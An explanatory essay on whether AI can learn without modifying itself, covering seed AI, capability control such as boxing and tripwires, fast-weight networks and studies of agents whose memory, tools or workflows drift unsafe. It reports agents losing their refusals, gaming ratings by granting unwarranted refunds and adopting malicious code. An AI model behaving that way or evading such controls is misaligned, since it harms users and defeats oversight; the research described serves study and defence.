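# Whether a safe AI can learn from experience without being able to modify itself

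## The proposal and the parts of a learning system

A learning system is a program that gets better at a task through experience. One proposal for making advanced AI safe is to let the machine observe, learn from what it observes and answer questions within set limits, but not alter its own program. Stricter versions also stop it from gathering resources, such as computing power or money, and from acting on the outside world. The proposal is attractive because the machine's knowledge could keep growing while its designers kept running the program they had tested.

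Early versions of the idea appeared in internet forum discussions of AI risk. In one, the AI improves only the data it works on. The argument was that a program that rewrites itself clumsily will probably break, and a malicious one could remove its own safety features. A program that cannot rewrite itself avoids both problems, but it also cannot fix its own bugs, though it could report them. It can become smarter only by acquiring better data. The proposer thought better data might be enough if it included a collection of useful reasoning methods, with a check on what gets added. The check would allow a rule for estimating how likely one statement is given another, but reject a rule that simply sets some statement's probability to zero.

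Another version lets the AI write code but not install it in itself. The system would have a part that works out answers, a store of beliefs, and a part that chooses among options. The first part may write a program and put it in the store, but the choosing part never receives an option to replace a piece of the AI or make unapproved changes to its beliefs. Critics replied that such an AI could write a second AI and run it, so the proposal depends on what counts as "itself".

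### Child machines, the intelligence explosion and seed AI

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed making a learning machine by programming a child's mind instead of an adult's. It would start with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and education through rewards, punishments and instructions would fill the sheets. The mechanism would change only between one child machine and the next, when the experimenter compared them and built a better one.

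Turing noticed that a learning machine sounds like a contradiction. A machine's rules of operation fix how it will react whatever happens to it, so it seems they cannot change. He answered that those rules do stay fixed, and that learning changes rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The proposal for a safe learner rests on much the same division between fixed and changeable rules. But Turing also expected some of the changeable rules to govern which step of reasoning the machine takes next, and he thought the machine would produce some of these itself. He wrote that such choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. A machine with a fixed program could therefore still produce much of what makes it clever, while its teacher remained largely ignorant of what was going on inside.

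I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that a learning machine could design its successor, which later caused alarm. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

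Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and the philosopher David Chalmers sets it out at the start of *The Singularity*. An ultraintelligent machine is defined as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good wanted this to happen, on the condition that the machine be docile, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument requires only that a machine design a successor and that somebody, or something, build it. The machine need not alter itself, so a ban on self-modification alone would not block an intelligence explosion.

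The idea of a machine that does the rebuilding on itself goes by the name "seed AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and later a prominent voice on its dangers, said in a mailing-list exchange of 1999 that he had invented the term, for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. A few years later Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, separated two kinds of self-improvement by dividing the process into an improver and the content it improves:

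- In weak self-improvement the improver stays constant while the content grows and feeds on itself. Human culture is his example: knowledge made further knowledge easier to acquire, while the brains doing the acquiring stayed essentially the same.
- In strong self-improvement, which defines a seed AI, better content makes the improver itself more intelligent, and the improver then produces better content again.

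The safe-learner proposal would in effect allow the weak kind and forbid the strong kind. The weak kind need not be slow or modest, since Yudkowsky's example of it is human culture, whose growth he describes as exponential. He also thought the strong kind need not take off at once, because he expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in its early stages.

Self-modification came to look dangerous for the same reason it looked powerful. Each rewrite produces a program that no person wrote, and that program carries out the next rewrite. It can edit any part of its code, including any safeguards.

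### One cycle of learning in a spam filter

A spam filter is about the simplest learning system in everyday use, and Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, give the whole of one in a dozen lines. The filter keeps one number, a weight, for every word it has met. All weights start at zero. When a message arrives, the program adds up the weights of the words in it, counting each word once, and calls the sum *s*. It then turns *s* into a probability that the message is spam:

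p = e^s / (1 + e^s)

A sum of zero gives p = 0.5, a large positive sum gives a value near 1, and a large negative sum gives a value near 0. The filter predicts spam if p is above 0.5 and legitimate mail otherwise.

Then the filter receives the right answer and applies its update rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the system. If the message was spam, the program adds (1 − p) × 0.02 to the weight of every word in it. If the message was legitimate, it subtracts p × 0.02 from each. The factor 0.02 is the learning rate, which keeps the steps small.

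Suppose the first message contains three words, one of them "prize". All three weights are zero, so p is 0.5 and the filter lets the message through. The user marks it as spam, and each weight rises by 0.5 × 0.02, to 0.01. If the same message comes again, their sum is 0.03, so p is 0.5075 and the filter predicts spam.

A single example can also mislead the filter. Suppose the next message is legitimate and contains "prize" and two new words. The sum is 0.01, p is about 0.5025, and the filter wrongly predicts spam. The correction lowers each of the three weights by about 0.01. This leaves the two new weights slightly below zero and the weight for "prize" almost at zero, so "prize" now has little effect on the filter's predictions. Corrections shrink as predictions improve. For a spam message that already scores 0.99, each weight moves by only 0.0002.

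The filter shows the parts that any learning system has, or could have.

| Part | What it is | In the spam filter | After one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets and that determine behaviour | One number per word | Change for the words in that message |
| Update rule | The procedure that turns experience into changes | The additions and subtractions above, with rate 0.02 | Same |
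| Architecture | The form of the computation that uses the weights | The sum, the formula for p and the definition of a word | Same |
| Goal | What learning tries to increase or reduce | The probability the filter gives to the correct labels | Same |
| Memory | Records that the system keeps and consults later | None apart from the weights | Same |
| Scaffold | The code, instructions, tools and files around the model | The mail program that delivers messages and acts on the verdict | Same |
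| Hardware | The physical machine | An ordinary computer | Same |

Only the first row changes, although the list of weights also grows because the filter adds a weight for each new word. This was enough to match specialised competitors on a collection of emails from the company Enron. With the cut-off set so that the filter marked 0.1% of legitimate mail as spam, it missed 1.72% of the spam, against 1.78% for the best entry in a 2005 competition. But Goodman and Yih had tuned their filter on that collection. On a second one, which they had never seen, it missed 6.6%, against 3.56% for the best competitor.

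Goodman and Yih, not the filter, changed the update rule and the architecture. They adjusted the learning rate and tried several other ways of turning a message into a list of features. A filter that rewrote its own definition of a word would be doing their part of the work. People disagree about whether the ordinary change in the filter's weights already counts as self-modification.

Larger systems offer more places to intervene. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes about thirty sublevels at which an AI might improve itself, from hardware through learning to the master algorithm. The paper argues that returns diminish at each level, but that gains at different levels could multiply. It also argues that a general AI might reach a mild form of superintelligence even without recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps bring about the next. If so, prohibiting an AI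 from rewriting its code would limit only one of several routes to great capability.

Today's large language models learn mostly before release. Developers run the update rule over vast amounts of data and then usually freeze the weights. In use, a model adapts through its context, which is the text it is currently processing, and through persistent memory, which is records the system saves in one session and reads in a later one.

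### Limiting what a system can do

The two broad ways to keep a powerful system from doing harm are to limit what it can do and to shape its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these capability control and motivation selection in *Superintelligence* (2014). Locking a door to prevent theft is an example of capability control, while hiring an honest employee who would not steal even with the door open is an example of motivation selection.

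*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists the main methods of capability control. "Boxing" reduces contact between the AI and the outside world. "Stunting" limits its abilities or the information it receives. "Tripwires" are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary. Incentive methods set up the AI's environment so that it gains by cooperating, for instance by discounting future rewards so steeply that a long plan is not worth the risk of discovery. Incentive methods fit poorly under capability control because they work only on a system that wants the rewards.

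The safe-learner proposal belongs mainly to capability control. It combines four restrictions:

- On self-change, the system may not alter some or all of its own parts.
- On resources, it may not exceed a set amount of computing power, memory or model size, or acquire more.
- On answers, it may reply only in limited forms, such as a yes, a number or a short text. An AI that only answers questions goes by the name "oracle".
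- On access, it may not reach networks, tools or people beyond a set boundary.

The spam filter meets all four restrictions without any effort by its designers. It cannot edit its code, it runs on one computer, it outputs only yes or no, and it receives only mail. These limits don't make it less useful, because sorting mail requires no more. A system that does scientific research or writes software is a harder case, because the restrictions may remove much of what makes it valuable. Bostrom raises this problem with stunting, noting that it is hard to weaken an AI enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, and that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

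Some people doubt that the first restriction is worthwhile. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the reading group's guide, thought that AIs reprogramming themselves on their own was the least likely of many scenarios. He pointed out that human minds cannot easily change their core code, and that evolution may have had good reason to make them that way. The human case does support the claim that a very capable learner doesn't need to rewrite its basic machinery, but Kelly's forecast now looks weaker. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that by May 2026 Claude was generating more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases. People still review that code, so Claude is not reprogramming itself on its own, but it now uses the skill required to do so every day.

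Another objection is that the restrictions might achieve little even if they work. According to the reading group's guide, boxing, stunting and tripwires may only stall a superintelligence, and a less careful developer could then overtake the restricted system with an unrestricted one. The guide also gives the counterargument that a limited AI might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one that shared its owners' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. The value of the restrictions therefore depends largely on how capable a learner can become while they still hold.

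## Where learning ends and self-modification begins

The rule that a learning system may not modify itself can mean at least three things:

- Under a total ban, nothing that affects the system's future behaviour may change.
- Under a fixed-program rule, stored knowledge may change, but the update rule, the goal and the code may not.
- Under a no-choice rule, any part may change, but never because the system chose the change.

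These rules permit very different machines.

### Why a total ban forbids learning

A system that learns from experience behaves differently later because of what happened earlier, so something inside it has to change. A total ban on self-modification would therefore forbid even the spam filter's small corrections to its word weights. It would also forbid a thermostat that records how long the room took to warm up yesterday and starts heating earlier today. In one online discussion, a participant pointed out that making a promise or learning a fact would count as self-modification too, since people presumably act differently afterwards than they otherwise would have.

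A learner can be described so that nothing in it changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent's policy as a function from its whole history of actions and observations to its next action. On this definition, a spam filter that has read a thousand messages still follows its original policy and merely has a longer history to apply it to. The same is true of Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is in each situation. The program's response to a given situation changes, but its policy does not. Self-modification enters the model only when an action both affects the world and specifies the policy that will pick the next action. If only one policy is available, the agent is an ordinary learner that cannot modify itself.

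This makes Turing's division between fixed and changeable rules exact. However, *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* shows how to rewrite programs that alter their own code as programs that do not. Whether a system modifies itself therefore depends on how its designer has divided it into parts, and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

### Data and program

The fixed-program rule allows the thermostat and a chess program that fills a table with the positions it has analysed. It also fits how *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies early learning programs. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program improved with feedback on its play, but the paper calls it and its contemporaries advanced learning systems rather than self-improving ones, because their architectures and learning algorithms stayed the same.

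A system can change its own code without learning. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's classification of self-improving systems, which starts with plain self-modification that need not improve anything. The example is a polymorphic virus, which keeps altering its own code. A system can also learn without changing its code, as a spam filter does.

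The rule depends on a line between program and data, which computers do not provide automatically. *Abstract Self Modifying Machines* (Godfroy, 2014) describes a program as something a machine can execute and data as something it can read and write. Languages such as C and Java keep the two apart, but Python has a command that runs text as code, and at the level of the machine both are numbers in the same memory. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) draws the line by location. An instruction that copies a value into memory is self-modifying only if the target location holds something executable, so copying the value into a register, one of the processor's small working stores, does not count.

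A system can get around this test by using an interpreter, a program that reads text in some programming language and carries out its instructions. The interpreter's own code never changes, but new text can make it do anything the language can express. A system that is allowed to write text files and run them through an interpreter therefore complies fully with the fixed-program rule, but can still end up behaving as if it had rewritten itself.

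Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes small programs in JavaScript, tests them and stores them in a library for later use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this bounded self-improvement because adding programs to the library doesn't change the model. It rates writing new skills as medium risk, editing the agent's own standing instructions as high and updating its weights as very high. Ren and colleagues count an agent's instructions, memory and tools as parts of the agent, so by their definition storing a new program updates the agent itself. The disagreement is about whether the library is part of the system, and the fixed-program rule does not settle that.

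People extend themselves in the same way. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, observes that humans cannot modify their own brain functions but invented calculators to do arithmetic differently. Using a calculator would break a rule that protects a person's method of doing arithmetic, but not one that protects only the brain.

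A commenter on the same article describes an agent that starts with one set of features (the properties of the data it uses) and gradually replaces them with better ones it finds. The commenter thinks such an agent might reach general intelligence, although this is not self-modification "in the classic sense". Whether the agent breaks the rule depends on whether its features count as knowledge or architecture.

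### What counts as choosing

The no-choice rule lets any part of the system change, so it doesn't need a line between data and program. The spam filter passes because a fixed procedure adjusts its weights whenever a label arrives. One example from Everitt and colleagues clearly fails. In it, an agent plays chess by submitting text, such as the name of a piece and a square. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's goal with one that is always fully satisfied. The agent submits that command in order to change its own goal.

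Their Mars rover is harder to judge. It drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes how it acts afterward. They count this as self-modification because the rover's own action caused it, but nobody would ordinarily say the rover chose the damage. A no-choice rule therefore has to specify whether it covers every change the system's actions cause or only the changes the system chooses for their effect on itself.

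The broad option forbids a good deal of learning, because a system that chooses what to examine also influences what it learns. A chess program, for instance, picks the positions it analyses and so determines which entries go into its table. The narrow option allows this, but an overseer enforcing it must know why the system acted, which is much harder to observe than what it did.

Training also gives a system indirect influence over its later self. Ren and colleagues distinguish two modes of self-improvement. In the direct mode, an agent edits its own instructions, memory or tools. In the indirect mode, a separate training procedure updates the weights using data from the agent's behaviour, so the agent influences its future weights without editing them itself.

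"Choosing" a change can also involve several tasks. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies modifications. A system that only proposes changes to itself has much less control over its future than one that does everything except apply them, but a loosely worded rule against a system choosing its own modifications could treat the two alike.

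The table applies the three rules to the hard cases. It uses the narrow version of the no-choice rule.

| Case | Total ban | Fixed-program rule | No-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a memory | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chess program filling a table | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Person making a promise | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the promise counts as a new goal | Forbidden if the aim is to bind one's later self |
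| Person buying a calculator | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the calculator counts as part of the person | Forbidden if the calculator counts as part of the person |
| Interpreter running new text | Forbidden | Allowed to the letter | Depends on who wrote the text, and why |
| Agent replacing its learned features | Forbidden | Depends on whether features are knowledge or architecture | Allowed if a fixed procedure does it, forbidden if the agent selects its own changes |

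### Networks that write weights

In some neural networks, the boundary between knowledge and program falls within a single calculation. A fast weight programmer, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in the early 1990s, has two networks. Ordinary training sets the slow network's weights, which then usually stay fixed. While the system runs, the slow network writes the fast network's weights, which change with every input.

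Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, give the simplest version. The slow network turns each input into three lists of numbers: a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*. The fast network is a grid of numbers *W*, which starts out filled with zeros. At each step the system computes

W_new = W_old + v ⊗ φ(k)

and then produces its output, W_new φ(q). Here φ is a fixed function, and the symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second, which gives a grid of the same shape as *W*.

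Suppose φ returns its input unchanged, the key is (1, 0) and the value is (3, 5). The two rows of the grid become (3, 0) and (5, 0). A query of (1, 0) now returns (3, 5), and a query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0). The network has stored the value under the key in its own weights.

If the same key arrives later with the value (1, 1), plain addition mixes old and new, and the query returns (4, 6). An improved version first looks up what the grid holds under the key and adds only the difference:

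W_new = W_old + η (v − W_old φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)

With the learning rate η set to 1, the query now returns (1, 1). This update follows the delta rule, a 1960 method for training networks, but here it runs while the network is in use. The slow network also sets the learning rate for each input. Irie and Gershman describe other researchers' finding that, with a certain setting of the slow weights, the fast network carries out a step of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, on examples in its input. Much the same arithmetic describes a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, so reading a text can count as a temporary change of weights.

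Whether the fixed-program rule allows a fast weight programmer depends on whether the fast weights count as knowledge or as part of the program. If they are knowledge, the slow network alone is the program, and the rule allows the system. But Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) start from the view that a network's weights are its program in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. If they are right, the slow network reprograms the fast one at every step, which the rule forbids.

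The same researchers asked who writes the slow weights. A third network could write them, and a fourth could write those of the third, but the network at the top would always have fixed weights. They removed the hierarchy by using one matrix that writes to itself. From each input, the matrix produces an output, a key, a query and a learning rate β. The update is

W_new = W_old + σ(β) (W_old φ(q) − W_old φ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)

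where σ is a fixed function that turns β into a number between 0 and 1. The term W_old φ(k) is what the matrix currently holds under the key. The term W_old φ(q) is the replacement, which also comes from the matrix. Every weight can change, including the weights that will produce the next key, query and learning rate.

The form of the equation, the functions φ and σ, the size of the matrix and the code that runs the system still stay fixed. Gradient descent trains only the starting weights. In the game experiments, the system also discarded its changes at the end of each episode.

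Those experiments suggest that weight changes during use matter more than self-reference. On unseen levels of six video games, the self-modifying network scored 20.0, and 15.3 with self-modification switched off. A system with separate slow and fast networks scored 18.6, and the difference between its score and the self-modifying network's was smaller than the spread of scores across runs and sets of levels. When the researchers wiped the changes at short regular intervals, the self-modifying network's score fell to 16.1, so its advantage depended on letting the changes accumulate. They also warned that nothing guarantees such a network's modifications will preserve its training objective in the long run.

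In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) question the distinction between knowledge and update rule. They argue that a network's architecture and its training procedure are the same kind of thing at different levels, each compressing its own stream of information at its own speed. On this view, the fixed-program rule only separates what changes quickly from what changes slowly or not at all, and designers can choose where to divide the two. Their own model, HOPE, learns its update algorithm as well as its content. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a later adaptation to images, found that unconstrained updates of this kind were unstable in vision networks and added a scheme to control the size of each step, which gave designers a practical reason to constrain the updates, apart from safety.

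Agents made of ordinary code have also moved from a fixed improver to an editable one. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that most self-improving systems have a fixed "meta agent" that modifies a base system, and merges the two into one program that can edit both. However, some part of the system always stays fixed. The most thoroughly self-modifying design in theory is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its program once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that even this machine runs on hardware it cannot alter.

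### Learning as a level of self-improvement

Alexey Turchin, whose scheme of about thirty sublevels of self-improvement was discussed earlier, counts learning as one of six main levels. The others are better hardware, rewriting code, changing goals, running more copies and acquiring resources. He acknowledges that definitions of self-improving AI typically leave out learning, but adds that learning and changing the program are similar in a neural network.

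Turchin also thinks that the most important learning may involve very little information. An AI could escape its computer by learning a single password, and a few general methods of reasoning could improve everything else it does. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed the best human players after hours of playing against itself, without recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a rule that exempts learning may leave out much of what makes a system powerful.

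One reply is that people can still understand the change if the learning algorithm is fixed and well understood. In the discussion below Arbital's article, one participant grants that a network in training is in some sense "improving itself", but answers that training does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. An AI that redesigned its own algorithms might change them that much. Another participant sees no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems designing AI, and argues that better design tools could increase or reduce people's understanding and control, depending on the tools.

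The legibility argument works well for the spam filter, where anyone can trace a weight back to the messages that changed it. It is weaker for large networks. The update equation of the self-referential matrix fits on one line, but when Irie and colleagues looked at the learning rates it had produced in the games, they found values between 0.50 and 0.65 and could interpret little beyond that. People who know the algorithm can tell how and where changes occur, so they can record and undo them. But a fixed program does not guarantee that anyone will understand what the changes mean.

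### A workable definition

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as altering the components that govern one's own learning and decision-making. This definition could include all training, because a network's weights govern its decisions. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) is more specific and separates changes to the learning algorithm, the representation, the architecture, the substrate and the procedure for choosing which changes to consider.

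A list is a more practical way to define the restriction. The designers name the protected parts and specify who or what may write to each one. Relative to that list, the system cannot modify itself if it has no way to write to a protected part, directly or through something it controls. For the spam filter, the update rule may write to the word weights when a user labels a message, and only the developers may write to anything else. For Voyager, the designers must decide whether to put the skill library on the list.

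The hard cases show what else such a list needs. An unprotected part must not be able to take over the work of a protected one, as text does when an interpreter runs it, so the list must include the permission to execute what the system has written as well as the code. If the system's behaviour supplies its own training data, the list must also name who selects the data and who starts the training. Changes to unprotected parts need a time limit or an explicit statement that they may last, because a note that disappears at the end of a task has much less influence than one the system reads every day. "Who may write" can mean developers alone, or it can include a person who approves changes the system has proposed.

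## What still changes when a model's weights are frozen

The simplest way to stop a model from modifying itself is to freeze its weights. After training, developers store the weights in a file that the running system can read but not write, and use that file to answer every request. Anyone with access can check that the weights haven't changed by comparing the file with the original. But a frozen model can still learn from the text in its context window, records of earlier sessions, and tools or instructions it has written for itself.

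### Context as a temporary change of weights

If a user gives a model ten sentences sorted into two invented categories, the model will often sort an eleventh correctly, even though the categories weren't in its training data. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the stored weights.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that its effect on any single input is nevertheless the same as that of a particular change in the weights. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. An attention layer gathers information from the surrounding text, and a small conventional network then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a grid of weights *W*. Let *x* be the query, the piece of text the model is working on, and let *C* be the context. The attention layer produces A(x) from the query alone and A(C, x) when the context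 is present. If A(x) is not zero, then removing the context and adding the following grid to *W* leaves the block's output for that query exactly as it was:

ΔW = (W [A(C, x) − A(x)]) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The term in square brackets is the change the context makes to the attention layer's output. The formula multiplies this change by *W*, multiplies each number in the result by each number in A(x) to make a grid, and divides the grid by the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). A grid made this way has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

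For a small example, let *W* be the identity grid [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which returns any input unchanged. Let the attention layer's output be (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The difference is (0, 2), and the sum of the squares of (1, 0) is 1, so

ΔW = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

The new grid, W + ΔW, is [[1, 0], [2, 1]]. It turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), which is what the original grid returns when the context is present. The rest of the block receives the same numbers in both cases, so the output is the same. Other grids would also work, since only the first column affects the input (1, 0). The formula gives the one that requires the smallest change, measured by the sum of the squared entries of ΔW.

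Dherin and colleagues checked a more general version of the result on a ten-layer transformer, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text and to a more realistic block design. This version covers only one step of generation, but a language model usually takes many steps to write an answer.

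The computer runs the ordinary calculation with the original weights, and ΔW only describes a different calculation that would have given the same output. ΔW also depends on the query. Suppose a second query gives (0, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it. The formula now gives [[0, 3], [0, 0]], while the grid from the first example would have had no effect on this query. ΔW applies only while the context is present, so the next conversation starts from the original weights.

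Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single grid that could replace a context for any query. In a one-layer model trained on simple regression problems, they fitted one grid to as many as 100 queries, and it came close to reproducing the context's effect on other queries. A developer could therefore turn a context into a lasting change of weights, with some error. Freezing the weights rules this out, but the same text can still be put in the prompt, where it has much the same effect.

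The theorem holds for any text, and even for a network with random weights that has never learned anything, so it does not on its own show that the model is learning. The evidence for learning comes from a separate experiment. Dherin and colleagues gave a small transformer a series of examples as context and trained a copy of it on the same examples. The error fell in similar ways in both, and the weight changes implied by the context pointed in much the same direction as those made by training. The task was again regression, which is far simpler than language.

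Freezing the weights therefore does little to limit how a model behaves while a context is present, but it guarantees that once the context is gone, the model returns to the state its developers tested.

### Persistent memory

Persistent memory weakens that guarantee, because an influence that would have ended with the conversation returns whenever the system retrieves a record of it in a later session.

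*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent's safety changes as the agent improves itself. It calls self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution" and tests four routes to it: the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows in a task).

Only the first route changes the weights, so freezing them blocks that route but leaves the other three open. On the first route, models that trained on tasks they had created themselves gradually became less safe on every test over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

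The clearest memory result comes from a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent worked on a standard collection of software bugs for three rounds and summarised useful strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining requests, roughly a quarter of the total. The weights were identical throughout, and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing.

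Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without thinking critically about it. The comparison cannot confirm this, because it only tests a prompt with strategies against a prompt without them. Any long technical text in the context might have caused some of the drop. The cause matters little for the safety of a frozen model, since an agent with a memory will always have such text in its context.

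For a second memory test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action that had earned high ratings over the one that served the user. They never did so without the memory. In one medical case, a model that had successfully calmed people in the past advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the test measures how readily models follow a misleading record, but not how often such records arise.

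They also let a customer service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, they found that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had begun to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This one incident was enough to change its behaviour, whereas the damage from retraining built up slowly.

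For the tool route, eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite a system file. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In another test, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models rejected only 7.28% of them. These figures reflect the models' existing carelessness more than any drift in their behaviour, but an agent that stores an unsafe tool can repeat the harm when it reuses the tool.

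An automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for a better workflow for an agent solving programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow, which made three separate attempts and picked the best, seemed harmless, but the picking step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

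### Whether newer models do better

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy, telling the coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Two follow-ups in 2026 tested stronger remedies and more recent models.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models memories that mixed correct information with subtly misleading entries. A typical misleading entry was mostly accurate but left out a warning. In 108 cases, the models answered questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy over three rounds, and each answer went into the memory for the next round.

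Misleading memories made unsafe answers much more common in these cases. In the first round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27.3% of the time without memory and 67.0% of the time with it. The average rate across the nine models barely changed with repetition alone, from 76% in the first round to 75% in the third, but it rose to 86% when a simulated user praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones.

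A second set of 83 cases, in which agents used tools such as email, provides weaker evidence that memory causes the failures. The model Qwen3-32B failed 77.1% of these cases in the first round with memory and 78.3% without it. The other model that Xie and colleagues tested both ways showed a similarly small difference.

On the question cases, safety instructions in the prompt cut unsafe answers in the first round from 76% to about 56%. A tool for correcting memory entries cut them to about 38%, but models also received a web search tool, which may explain part of the drop. The correction tool helped much less on the tool-use cases. Models also became worse at spotting misleading entries in later rounds.

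In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran memory and tool tests like those of Shao and colleagues on eleven newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe outcomes for five of them. The memory figures are averages over the same four areas of work, and "warned" means the prompt included a safety reminder.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory, warned | Malicious code | Malicious code, warned |
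|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 62.5 | 32.5 | 83.7 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | 12.5 | 75 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 15 | 65 | 65 | 88.2 | 86.8 |

With memory, ten of the eleven newer models behaved unsafely in 62.5% to 80% of cases, similar to the average of 71.8% in the earlier study. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made no unsafe choices in 40 cases. Persistent memory therefore doesn't have to make a frozen model unsafe, although 40 cases is a small test. In other tests, the same model adopted most of the malicious code without a warning, and it handled 40% of the tool-reuse tasks unsafely whether or not it was warned.

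Some newer models responded far better to warnings about malicious code. Gemini 3 Pro went from accepting nearly all of it to accepting almost none, which suggests it could recognise the danger but did not check for it unless warned. Warnings about memory worked less reliably. GPT-5.2 stopped making unsafe choices in sales but still made them in every customer service case, and two other models became worse in sales after the warning. All eleven models date from before February 2026, so current ones may behave differently.

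### Instructions that an agent edits itself

Many agents also load a text file that describes their character, values and rules. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, this file is called SOUL.md, and the agent may edit it. Since the model reads the file as part of its context, an edit can change the agent's behaviour immediately without changing the weights. Under the definition given earlier, such an edit counts as self-modification if the designers have listed the file as a protected part.

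Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description file undoes the effects of editing it. The original called for careful answers and attention to uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers, then ran the agent through interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence. The agent chose what to save in memory. Tallam then restored the original self-description and left the memory in place.

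At each stage the agent answered five work questions, such as whether to install a security patch when information was incomplete, and a second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The average score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and the memory, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

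This very small experiment used five questions and one family of models, and the judge came from the same family. The result is also less surprising than it sounds. The agent still had a reason to give quick, confident answers, because the interactions used to build its memory had rewarded them.

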